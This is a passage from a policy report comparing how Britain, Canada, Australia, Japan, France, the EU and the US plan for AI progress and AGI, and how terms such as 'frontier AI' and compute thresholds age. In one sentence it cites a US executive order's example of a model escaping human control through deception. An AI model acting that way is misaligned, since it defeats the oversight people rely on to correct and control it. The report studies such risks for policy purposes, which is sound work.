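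The government designed the strategy for the current Parliament, which can run until the summer of 2029, but several of its commitments run longer. These include spending 5% of national income on security by 2035 and helping organisations change their encryption by the same year, because quantum computers may one day break the codes in use now. No quantum computer could do that in 2025, so the government was setting a date to be ready for a capability that did not yet exist. It could have done the same for an AI ability, such as running a cyberattack from start to finish.

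### One picture of 2030, or three?

The security strategy was meant to bring the government's other work together, and its passages on public computing closely follow Clifford's wording, including his remark that public capacity will "almost certainly" be the smallest part of the total. It also repeats the 20-fold target, but omits his judgement that experts expect rapid progress to continue.

| Document | Looks ahead to | On the pace of technology | Main measures on AI |
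|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan and response | About 2035 for infrastructure, 2030 for targets | Experts expect rapid progress to continue | 20-fold public computing, zones for data centres, a body to back national AI firms |
| Strategic Defence Review | 2035 for the force, 2040 for the security context | Faster than at any time in human history | Autonomous systems, a digital network for targeting by 2027 |
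| National Security Strategy | The end of this Parliament, 2029 at the latest | Too fast for international rules to keep up | The same computing target, faster adoption, the AI Security Institute |

The 2025 strategies agree that technology is moving quickly, that Britain must adopt it sooner, and that the country can't do everything alone, but they give AI different roles. Clifford's plan treats it as a source of growth that will probably keep improving, the defence review as part of a mixed force, and the security strategy as something states compete for. These roles don't contradict each other, but they would lead to different priorities if money were short. Clifford's plan, the January response and the security strategy share only one figure for 2030, the amount of public computing power. That is an input, so it is compatible with every scenario the Government Office for Science wrote,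 from AI Disappoints to the one with a disputed AGI.

Neither the January response nor the security strategy refers to those scenarios. Clifford's plan came out before the full report was public, and it makes a simple comparison of the same kind, between slower and continued progress. The security strategy's omission is harder to justify, since the government had released the full scenarios two months earlier. Ministers mention earlier work on AI among the strategy's inputs, and that work may include the scenarios, but the text does not show that anyone tested the policies against them.

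Testing the strategies against different scenarios might have been useful. In AI Disappoints, investors lose interest in AI, so the special zones for data centres could leave private owners with half-empty buildings. That is an argument for letting private companies carry the financial risk of the buildings. In the scenario with a disputed AGI, ministers would need somebody to tell them whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true, and the AI Security Institute would probably be the only public body in Britain able to try. That is an argument for spending more on the institute. The government was already doing some of both, but it couldn't show how much of either was enough.

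### Parliament asks what "sovereign" means

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, examined the security strategy and reported on 27 March 2026. It listed the growing sophistication of AI as one of three developments that had challenged the assumptions behind British and European security, alongside Russia's invasion of Ukraine and America's turn away from Europe. Its comments on AI were mostly about sovereign capabilities, the technologies a country can develop and control for itself. The strategy promises more of these capabilities but does not define the term.

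Several witnesses discussed what sovereignty in AI would require. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute suggested that it could mean being able to develop, host, understand, test and govern systems. Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, wanted to use threat scenarios to decide how much sovereignty Britain needed, and thought it should at least know enough to be a "smart customer". Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore, warned that a foreign partner could hold a "strategic veto" by delaying software updates or permissions when Britain needed them.

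The committee concluded that AI was an area of British strength in which "some level of sovereignty" was desirable. It asked for a written definition of sovereignty, with different levels for different technologies, and an order of priority. In its recommendations, it did not ask what the government expects AI to be able to do, although the answer would affect the level of sovereignty needed. The department responsible for AI had declined to send a minister to give evidence to the inquiry, so the committee lost its best opportunity to ask in person.

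The government turned down the request in its reply, which the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published on 24 June 2026. Ministers wanted a "flexible approach" instead of a strict definition. They argued that any published list could become outdated as technology advanced and could show hostile states where Britain was weak.

The second reason is fair, though the government could have given the committee a confidential list. The first is less convincing, because a review clause could keep a list up to date, and ministers already publish lists of this kind. In the same reply they cite the 17 sensitive areas of the economy in which the National Security and Investment Act lets them block foreign takeovers, and say these give businesses a predictable system. They also promise that the Defence Investment Plan will set ten-year priorities, which will be at least as exposed to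 changes in technology.

### Dependence on AI built abroad

When ministers spoke in 2026 about relying on other countries, they mostly discussed the United States and defence in general, with AI as one example. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, told the committee that he did not accept the premise of "de-risking" the American relationship. He also doubted that Britain could control every stage of a technology, but thought it had great strengths in some of them. Starmer argued for interdependence without overdependence at the Munich Security Conference in February.

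By June the language was somewhat sharper. In their reply to the committee, ministers described a world "where dependencies are increasingly weaponised" and wanted to move away from overdependence on any one state. They listed a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund among the measures to strengthen the country. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* had already described this money as up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit to invest in British companies.

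The £500 million excludes public computing power, but it is small compared with what the government spends on other protection against dependence. The British nuclear warhead programme gets £15 billion in this Parliament, 30 times as much. The fund can buy useful stakes in young companies, but it can't pay for a British rival to the largest American developers, and ministers don't claim that it will.

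Whether this is enough depends on how much work AI takes over, which the strategies do not forecast. If AI remains a good assistant, a government that loses access to an American model can switch to a slightly worse one. If AI comes to do most of the work in a tax office or a military headquarters, losing access could stop the work, because the staff who used to do it will have gone. America's allies come close to that position in the Take-Off scenario.

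The temporary American restriction on foreign use of an Anthropic model in June 2026 had already shown that the risk was real. Neither stakes in British start-ups nor the AI Security Institute's skill in testing models would have restored access. A stock of older models that the government could run on its own computers would have kept some services going, and the country could probably afford this modest form of sovereignty.

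## What do Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the EU expect?

Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the European Union (EU) rely on American models much as Britain does. None of their main AI plans gives a date for AGI. Australian ministers mention AGI as a threat, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, mentions it as a goal. The Canadian and Japanese governments don't describe it as either.

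### Canada: new jobs and a target for 2034

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a new national AI strategy on 4 June 2026 (*Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, had received more than 11,000 submissions and advice from a 28-member task force. The full text is *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026).

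The government never mentions AGI or superintelligence in its 50-page plan. Its closest statement to a forecast is "What we are seeing today is only the beginning", which, like the forecast in NSM-25, does not specify how capable AI will become. In the conclusion, ministers write that AI is moving "faster than any strategy can anticipate" and promise to keep reviewing and updating the plan, but they don't say how often or what would prompt a change.

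The strategy does give dates for other things, including the Canadian government's projection of more than 250,000 new AI-related jobs by 2031 and its target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%. The adoption target ignores how capable the AI is, since a firm that uses it to sort photographs counts the same as one run largely by AI. Officials also cite a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year, before counting any effect of the strategy. Over ten years that adds up to between 3% and 12%, which would be welcome but is small for a technology that could do most office work.

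Canadian ministers want AI that will "augment human expertise rather than displace it". They project how many jobs AI will create but not how many it will remove, although they note in one chart that entry-level roles are shrinking. Statistics Canada will track the effects on the labour market. Someone who expected AGI by 2031 would want to know the net change in jobs, but would probably doubt that anyone could estimate it.

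According to Canada's AI strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government treats this mainly as a problem of low trust and poor training, which it plans to solve with free courses and better privacy law. But some of those people may have been listening to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and free courses on how to use AI do not address that worry. In the same section, ministers credit Hinton, Bengio and a third researcher with helping to invent modern AI.

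Canadian officials come closest to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a profile of LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit laboratory in Montreal. LawZero is building AI to oversee the AI agents that leading companies deploy, which the profile describes as an effort to keep "increasingly capable AI" aligned with human interests. Canada's AI strategy promises support for research into models with safety at their core, but doesn't name a sum. It gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million to track emerging risks and evaluate models, a tenth of the C$500 million set aside for investment in growing technology companies. None of these measures depends on AGI being near.

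Canada's government is much more specific about foreign control. It warns that dependence on foreign models creates "potential points of leverage", especially in defence, and wants computing that no foreign government can restrict or withdraw. The United States restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model in the same month. Officials quote an estimate that Canadian companies may need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The Canadian-controlled projects under negotiation would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then, so even if all are built, Canadian firms would still run most of their AI on capacity that others control.

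The strategy mostly leaves out defence, apart from a promise to favour technology with both military and civilian uses. The defence department has had its own AI strategy since 2024, which aims to make the organisation "AI-enabled" by 2030. Like the target for businesses, the 2030 target is for adopting AI.

### Australia: AGI as a "future prospect"

The Australian government published its *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The plan mentions AGI once, on page 34, in a statement that national security agencies work with foreign partners on emerging threats, such as "the future prospect of AI systems achieving Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".

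This only just counts as naming a level of AI beyond present systems. Ministers don't define AGI, explain why it would be a threat or suggest when it might come. They mention it only as an example in a sentence about international cooperation, so a study that ignored passing mentions would probably leave it out. The word "prospect" suggests that officials expect to have to deal with AGI. That is a little stronger than the British government's position in 2021, which treated AGI as a possibility, but it is still too weak to be a basis for planning.

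The sentence also assigns AGI to agencies that the plan does not cover. According to a note on page 2, the plan is separate from the AI work of the defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, so their planning for AGI happens elsewhere, much of it presumably in secret. The main civilian exception is a new AI Safety Institute, which will test models, monitor their emerging capabilities and advise ministers and regulators.

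The rest of the plan is about existing AI. Ministers want more data centres, training for workers and wider use by small firms. They write that AI "should enable workers' talents, not replace them". The forecast with a specific date that they rely on most is for electricity. In it, the market operator allows for data centres' demand to triple by 2030, from about 2% of the grid's supply.

The department gives a far bigger number on the web page for the consultation that led to the plan, where it expects AI and automation to add as much as 600 billion Australian dollars a year to national output by 2030, about a fifth of the present economy. This is weak evidence of what officials expect, because the figure is an upper limit that includes automation of every kind, and ministers left it out of the plan. If officials believed it, they would be expecting something close to transformative AI by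 the end of the decade, and the plan's modest training programmes would be badly inadequate.

Ministers call the plan a "starting point" and promise to refine it, but again do not say how often. They will follow progress through the national statistics office, reports on jobs and skills, and a tracker of how many businesses use AI. Because these sources measure use, if a laboratory built a model that could do most of an accountant's job, the tracker would not reflect it until accounting firms had bought it. The AI Safety Institute might notice much earlier, but its stated job is helping to keep laws and safety measures up to date, and the plan does not connect the institute's findings to the targets for skills or adoption.

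The government has made some preparation for surprises. It expects AI to "create new and unknown threats" and will consider how its general framework for managing crises should handle harm from AI. This is sensible because it would help with a serious incident next year as much as with AGI.

The Australian government released its National Defence Strategy and an investment programme on 16 April 2026 (Australian Department of Defence, *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program*, 2026). *NDS 2026* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, observes that AI is now a "core enabler", which it was not in the 2024 strategy. Cyber Daily, a security news site, quotes a passage that lists AI and autonomy alongside undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, quantum technologies and others as capabilities that can give an "asymmetric advantage".

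The defence department used a similar list in August, when it launched a ten-year plan for military research (Cyber Daily, *Artificial intelligence a key area of Australia's 2026 Defence Innovation* (2026)). The *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* lists AI as one of six priorities, next to high-energy lasers (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). This presents AI as one kind of equipment, but AGI would change how people designed and used everything else on the list. The format therefore fits an expectation of useful, fairly narrow AI, though it may also just reflect how research departments divide their budgets.

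### Japan: two plans in seven months

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025 to encourage AI research and use. Article 18 provides for a national plan, and the cabinet adopted the first, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, on 23 December 2025 (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025). It adopted a second on 14 July 2026, according to the *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026). The Cabinet Office's English versions are provisional translations, so their exact wording may be unreliable.

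Neither of Japan's plans includes AGI in its aims or its account of the risks. But the later one, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), makes a bolder claim about AI's abilities than any in the Canadian or Australian plans. It states that "AI creating AI" has "become possible through the practical application of AI coding".

This could mean that AI now writes much of the software used to build AI systems, which was true by 2026, or that AI improves AI with little human help. The reference to coding makes the first reading more likely. Either way, officials present it as something that has already happened, and they do not assign anyone to monitor how far it goes.

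Officials revised their view quickly between the two plans. In December they described agents that carry out business tasks as a new development and listed mostly familiar risks, such as false answers, bias, disinformation and cyberattacks. By July they thought AI was becoming "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution for organizations and society". They worried that chains of malfunctions could cause large failures, and that AI could find and attack unknown weaknesses in computer systems without help. They also planned to study an "AI economic sphere" in which agents trade with one another.

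Japan therefore has the best record of revising its plans among the governments discussed here. The Basic Plan provides for follow-up, monitoring and revision, according to the OECD's policy database. The cabinet revised it within seven months. Under the July plan, the government's AI headquarters will also collect news of technical trends and incidents, so that ministries can check whether their rules, including the 2025 act, still fit.

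The new orders mostly concern cyber defence. The government will search its critical systems for weaknesses with "highly capable frontier AI", warn the operators of essential services, and hire more technical staff for its AI Safety Institute, which will evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. Officials thought models with strong hacking ability had arrived or soon would, but the orders would make sense even if AI made no further general progress after that.

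A footnote on economic growth gives the clearest idea of what Japanese officials expect from AI overall. It cites a projection that faster adoption of AI will raise the annual growth of total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.2 percentage points. Over ten years that would make the economy about 2% larger than it would otherwise be. The same footnote projects more than 100 trillion yen of public and private investment in AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040, which is a lot of money for such a small gain. However, the two figures may come from separate projections, and building chips for export earns money whether or not Japanese firms use AI well.

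Japan's industrial plan also rests on an assumption about general models, that they will stay weak in specialised fields. The government wants to lead in "vertical AI", meaning systems for a single field such as shipbuilding or materials, trained on the unwritten knowledge of experienced workers. If one American model could learn any trade from a few manuals, a separate system for shipyards would lose much of its value. The other half of the plan, robots and other "physical AI", depends less on this assumption, because a very capable model would still need machines to act through.

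Japanese ministers are less worried than others about AI taking over work. Japan's population is shrinking, and officials present AI as an answer to labour shortages. They are still concerned about employment and will study how AI replaces workers and how it complements them, but a country short of nurses and lorry drivers has less to fear from automating those jobs. That may be why Japan's plan describes AI running whole operations without promising, as Canadian and Australian ministers do, that it won't displace people.

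### France: a forecast of what AI will not do

The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, led a French government commission on AI that reported in March 2024. Its members included Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long doubted that language models lead to human-level intelligence. The report is advisory, so it binds the government less than the Canadian or Japanese plans do.

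The French commission wrote "nous n'anticipons ni chômage de masse, ni accélération automatique de la croissance" ("we anticipate neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of growth"), and it did not think AI would replace people in the next few years. This is the closest that any of these countries' plans comes to committing to a timeline, and it implies slow change. But the commission also warned against underestimating AI's effects in the long run.

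Their growth estimate was still large. With the right policies, AI could add 250 to 420 billion euros to annual output after ten years, or very roughly 9% to 15% of the economy. They asked for about 5 billion euros a year for five years. They also wanted a world AI organisation to evaluate systems, which people could support regardless of when they expect transformative AI.

The National Strategic Review of July 2025, the main French defence document, is best known for asking the country to prepare for a possible major, high-intensity war in Europe by 2030. French planners thought the danger serious enough to attach a year to an uncertain event and build budgets around it. The review covers AI as one of several technologies that are changing warfare.

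### The European Union: AGI as a reason to build

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. To make the case for very large computing centres, the Commission said it expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities towards AGI, which it described as able to match people on complex and varied tasks. The plan gives no date beyond "next generation", which could mean quite soon, since companies release new models every few months. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was bolder in a speech that May, when she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year.

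The centres, called AI gigafactories, would each have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as the largest of the EU's existing "AI factories". The Commission wanted up to five, with a 20 billion euro fund to attract private investors. It also wanted to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

The gigafactories come closer than anything else these governments have ordered to depending on very capable AI, because few European companies need 100,000 chips for ordinary work. But that number is less ambitious than the language used to describe the plan, since Elon Musk's company xAI already had about that many chips running in a single centre in 2024. A European site that opened several years later would have newer chips and would still probably be well behind the largest American sites. The budget is consistent with wanting European firms to be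 able to train large models, but the Commission would have needed much more if it had seriously expected to compete for AGI.

The Apply AI Strategy of 8 October 2025 is closer to the Canadian and Japanese plans. The Commission encouraged companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they face a strategic decision, put together about 1 billion euros for using AI in fields such as health and manufacturing, and planned an observatory to track AI's effects on each sector. It also proposed an initiative to bring together European developers of frontier models. Most of these measures would work whether or not AGI was coming, as would the AI Act, which singles out the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them.

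### The report that these governments share

Governments can draw on a shared source for their forecasts, the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the research on general-purpose AI and its risks. After the Bletchley Park summit, 30 countries, including Canada, Australia, Japan and France, nominated experts to advise on the report, as did the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations.

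The 2026 edition considers three paths plausible for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its current rate, or it could speed up dramatically if AI systems began to accelerate AI research. British officials used almost the same three paths in their June 2026 scenarios.

The Australian plan cites the report's 2025 edition, but only as evidence that Australia contributes to AI safety research. The Canadian strategy praises the report's chair but doesn't mention the report. Japanese officials don't use it in their account of the risks, and the French commission finished its work before the report existed. The European Commission's sentence about a leap towards AGI is consistent with only part of the report's range.

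Governments could easily have tested their plans against different rates of AI progress. Canada, for example, projects 250,000 new jobs by 2031. If progress slows, that number looks reasonable, and training people for those jobs is worth the money. If progress continues at its current pace, firms may need fewer people for the same work, so officials would have to count the jobs lost as well as the jobs gained. If progress speeds up, students could finish courses for jobs that AI already does. A government could keep the target in all three cases, but it would know what to watch for and might shorten the courses.

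One reason not to use the range is that, like the British scenarios, it has no probabilities. Another is that industry ministries and cabinet offices write the strategies. They want firms to adopt AI, and discussing dramatic acceleration would make investors and workers nervous.

### Does dependence on American models explain the differences?

| Government | Nearest to a forecast | Main dated goals or estimates |
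|---|---|---|
| Canada | Present AI is "only the beginning" | 250,000 new jobs by 2031, 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 |
| Australia | AGI is a "future prospect" and a threat | Data centres' electricity demand triples by 2030 |
| Japan | "AI creating AI" is already possible | More than 100 trillion yen of investment by fiscal 2040 |
| France | No mass unemployment, no automatic growth | 250 to 420 billion euros more output after ten years |
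| European Union | The next models bring a leap towards AGI | Triple data centre capacity in five to seven years |

Economists estimate that ten years of AI would add about 2% to output in Japan, 3% to 12% in Canada and 9% to 15% in France. They used different methods and measures, so the ranking means little, but none of the estimates is consistent with machines doing most cognitive work cheaply and widely within the decade. The estimates are less decisive about transformative AI, because an enormous change can start slowly. Output per person in Britain grew by less than 1% a year for most of the industrial revolution.

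Dependence on American models doesn't explain which governments mention AGI, since all five depend on them. Canada and Australia make the best comparison, because both are close American allies with few large developers. Canadian ministers write about "hegemons" and foreign leverage but don't mention AGI. Australian ministers, who are negotiating a technology agreement with Washington and hope to export computing power, do mention it. If anything, the government less worried about dependence has publicly expressed more concern about AGI, though with so few cases this could easily be chance.

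The purpose of each passage better explains these differences. The Australian phrase comes from a passage on work with foreign security agencies, whose job is to list threats. The Commission needed a reason to spend billions on chips, and AGI is a good one. The Commission also had the budget and the market to make an attempt at AGI look credible, while a smaller country would gain little by declaring a goal it could not reach. Canadian and Japanese ministers were mainly trying to persuade reluctant businesses to use AI, and talking about AGI does not help with that.

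Concern about dependence explains Japan's measures on sovereignty. Japanese officials write that the country "must avoid excessive dependence on any particular country or company", and the AI service for 180,000 government employees is designed to avoid relying on one model. They also want other countries to depend on Japan for chips, equipment and materials. Japan has a better bargaining position than most countries, and it would be stronger if AGI were close, because whoever was building it would need more of all three.

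Canada has responded to its dependence on American AI by forming an alliance with Germany, launched in February 2026, to share models, infrastructure and research with other democracies. The alliance could give its members a decent substitute for today's American AI. If only American companies reached AGI, the members would want a promise of access to it, and the measures on dependence in the Canadian and Japanese plans do not include one. Australia is working towards arrangements with leading AI companies, and these might include such a promise. Its ministers say the aim is to show a willingness to work with innovators and to improve the country's AI capabilities.

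## Do terms such as "frontier AI" avoid the timeline question?

A government that leaves AGI out of its plans still needs a name for the models it wants to test or regulate. Most use "frontier AI", though American and European officials have also used "dual-use foundation model", "covered frontier model" and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". None of these terms requires officials to say when they expect AI to match people. But their definitions go out of date in different ways, and by 2026 this was causing practical problems in Brussels.

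### Five definitions

For the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as good as "today's most advanced models". In 2023 that mainly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Officials left out narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and noted that later frontier systems might not be language models. The summit itself also covered some narrow AI with potentially dangerous abilities, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

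A year later, in NSM-25, Biden defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments.

His earlier Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the term "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and were useful in many settings. They also had to perform very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that they would. Biden's examples were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model could meet this definition even if it had safeguards. Until the commerce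 secretary set a better test, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities.

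Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the shortest definition. A covered frontier model is one that scores above the threshold the NSA director sets for a classified test of hacking ability. The text in the Federal Register gives no number and doesn't explain what makes a model "frontier".

| Term | Date | Main test | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI (UK papers) | October 2023 | As good as the best current models, or better | Not stated |
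| Dual-use foundation model (Executive Order 14110) | October 2023 | Large general model that is good at dangerous tasks; reporting above 10^26 operations | Commerce secretary, for reporting |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk (EU) | 2024 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | European Commission |
| Frontier AI model (NSM-25) | October 2024 | Close to the best current performance on benchmarks | Not stated |
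| Covered frontier model (Executive Order 14409) | June 2026 | Hacking ability | NSA director |

The British definition and NSM-25 compare a model with the best ones available. Executive Order 14409 relies on a dangerous ability, while Executive Order 14110 combines dangerous abilities with a count of operations. The EU's definition uses a count of operations as a quick way to find the models it is meant for, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes as "the most advanced models at that point in time" and others with an equivalent impact.

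### The best model of the day

A definition relative to the best current model never goes out of date, because some model will always be the best. Officials could reuse NSM-25's definition in 2035 without changing a word. The drawback is that it doesn't specify what the models can do.

In 2023 the UK government wrote that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, struggled with most tasks, often got stuck in loops and could not correct themselves. They could, among other things, organise parties in a simulated world like The Sims. In April 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit without human help, a task that Epoch AI's researchers believed would take an engineer weeks. The term "frontier AI" covers both the chatbots of 2023 and the agent of 2026.

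Suppose a department promised in 2023 that its staff would check everything frontier AI produced. At first, that would have meant reading a chatbot's answers. Three years later, it would mean reviewing thousands of lines of code that nobody had watched the system write. The promise would still make sense as written, but the department would need different staff and a much bigger budget to keep it.

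Relative definitions also drop models that fall behind. A model that could help a criminal break into a bank in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when it is no longer near the cutting edge and perhaps anyone can download it. The Commission partly allows for this by saying that membership of the EU's class may change with the state of the art and with society's adaptation to advanced models. The old model matters less if banks have fixed their software by 2028, but otherwise its lower rank is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

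The word "today's" in the British wording is also ambiguous. If it refers to October 2023, the threshold is fixed, and a large share of the models released by 2026 are frontier AI. If it refers to the time of reading, only the current leading models qualify. Officials probably meant the second, because in Annex A the UK government dated its description of frontier AI "As of October 2023".

But one sentence in Annex A fits neither reading. It says that to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy, more autonomy, a better grasp of the physical world and some ability to improve themselves after release. Yet the best models of 2023 already met the definition, since it only required matching the best models of the time. The paper later notes that most definitions of AGI would require the same abilities as those listed in Annex A.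 The term "frontier AI" therefore seems to refer here to something much closer to AGI than the definition requires.

### Counting operations

A count of operations has a practical advantage over the other tests, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. In 2023 British officials wrote that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a bigger model would gain, so a regulator who waits for test results learns that a model is dangerous only after it has been trained. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a volume for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

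An ordinary laptop would need 30 million years to perform 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At that rate, it would need about 300,000 years to reach the EU's threshold and about 3 million to reach Biden's.

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of Biden's. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest run would reach 10^26 after one year, 5×10^26 after two and 2.5×10^27 after three. At that rate, the largest runs would take only about 17 months to grow tenfold, from the EU's threshold to Biden's.

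A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models. In 2024 the Commission wrote that a handful of companies developed models in its class. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. If all of them count as posing systemic risk, the class no longer includes only the most advanced models.

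A compute threshold can also miss the best models. GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch AI attributes this to improvements in post-training, which teaches the model to use what it has learned. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much computing power on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training, so a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

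By those proportions, if a hypothetical model took 2×10^26 operations to pre-train and 2×10^24 to post-train, the newer methods could produce an equally good model with 2.2×10^25 operations in all. Biden's order would have required the developer to report the first model but not the second. Both models would exceed the EU's threshold.

Most leading models since GPT-4 seem to have stayed well under Biden's threshold. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that most of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's computing power, which would be 6×10^25 operations if GPT-4 used 2×10^25. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its rivals. Trump had revoked Biden's order before most of these models came out, so nobody had to deal with leading models that fell below its threshold. But the assumption that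 pre-training accounts for nearly all the computing power, which was sound in October 2023, had begun to fail within a year.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would need more computing power than GPT-4.5. It also pointed out that "training compute" is hard to define. If a large model writes the examples that a small model learns from, a company could count the large model's training towards the small one's total or leave it out. That choice could determine whether the small model crosses a legal threshold.

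The AI Act has remedies for both kinds of error. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's abilities do not justify the label, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary. These provisions make 10^25 a reasonable first guess, though each correction applies to only one model.

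### Naming the danger

Definitions based on dangerous abilities don't depend on how developers build a model, so new training methods can't make them obsolete. They are also the only kind that could help answer the timeline question. If officials state an ability clearly, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, a test can show when a model has it. A relative definition can't provide such a date, because there is always a most capable model.

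The main weakness of definitions based on capability is that they depend on the quality of the tests. British officials wrote in 2023 that users often found abilities that pre-release tests had missed, and that better prompts, tools and supporting software could make a finished model more capable at little cost. A model could therefore fall below the threshold in the NSA's test in June and exceed it by December without any retraining. Biden's order partly guarded against this by including models that could easily be modified to cross its threshold, though what counts as easy will change as the tools improve.

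A dangerous ability can also stop being dangerous. A model that finds a certain kind of software flaw is a threat while most systems have the flaw, but much less of one after everybody has installed the fix. The NSA will have to decide whether to raise its threshold as the best models improve or keep it at a fixed level of skill. If the level is fixed, ordinary models will eventually qualify, and the government could end up offering 30-day reviews for dozens of routine releases. Raising the threshold would gradually make the term mean roughly what "frontier AI" means now. Because the test is classified, outsiders may not notice which option the agency has chosen.

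### "As needed"

Review clauses are the usual answer to these problems. Biden told the commerce secretary to update the reporting conditions "as needed on a regular basis". In NSM-25 he ordered periodic reviews of the framework for using AI in national security, as well as yearly reviews of departments' own guidance. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks. According to a recital to the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold "should be adjusted over time".

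These clauses give someone the power and some duty to act, but except for the yearly reviews of guidance, they let that person decide when. For example, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the European Commission would brief governments that September on plans to update the threshold, which it could do on its own authority. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, who has little interest in reducing that burden, also supported a revision, along with a procedure for companies to contest the label. In October, Erben and colleagues recommended regular review periods and continuing assessment by experts.

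According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026. The Commission's own copy of the law, consolidated on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, although the rules for these models were to become enforceable in August. Leaving the threshold unchanged was legal because the law's phrase "when necessary" sets no deadline.

The delay may have good reasons. Companies plan training runs far ahead and want to know which rules will apply, so a threshold that moved every few months would be a nuisance. A higher threshold would also have drawbacks. On Epoch AI's estimates, raising it to 10^26 would have taken many of the best models of 2025 out of the presumption, while keeping less capable models that used more computing power. The Commission could avoid this by adding good benchmarks first. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act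 secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which officials made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. If so, they were planning to revise the threshold before the criteria that could make up for its faults.

### "Increasingly capable"

Drafters can also hedge in the verb or the adverb. NSM-25 uses "may continue", which commits its drafters to nothing. Canadian officials used "increasingly capable" in their 2026 strategy, which implies that AI is improving but not how fast. The phrase would fit a rise from four-minute to five-minute software tasks just as well as the rise from four minutes to 12 hours that British officials reported.

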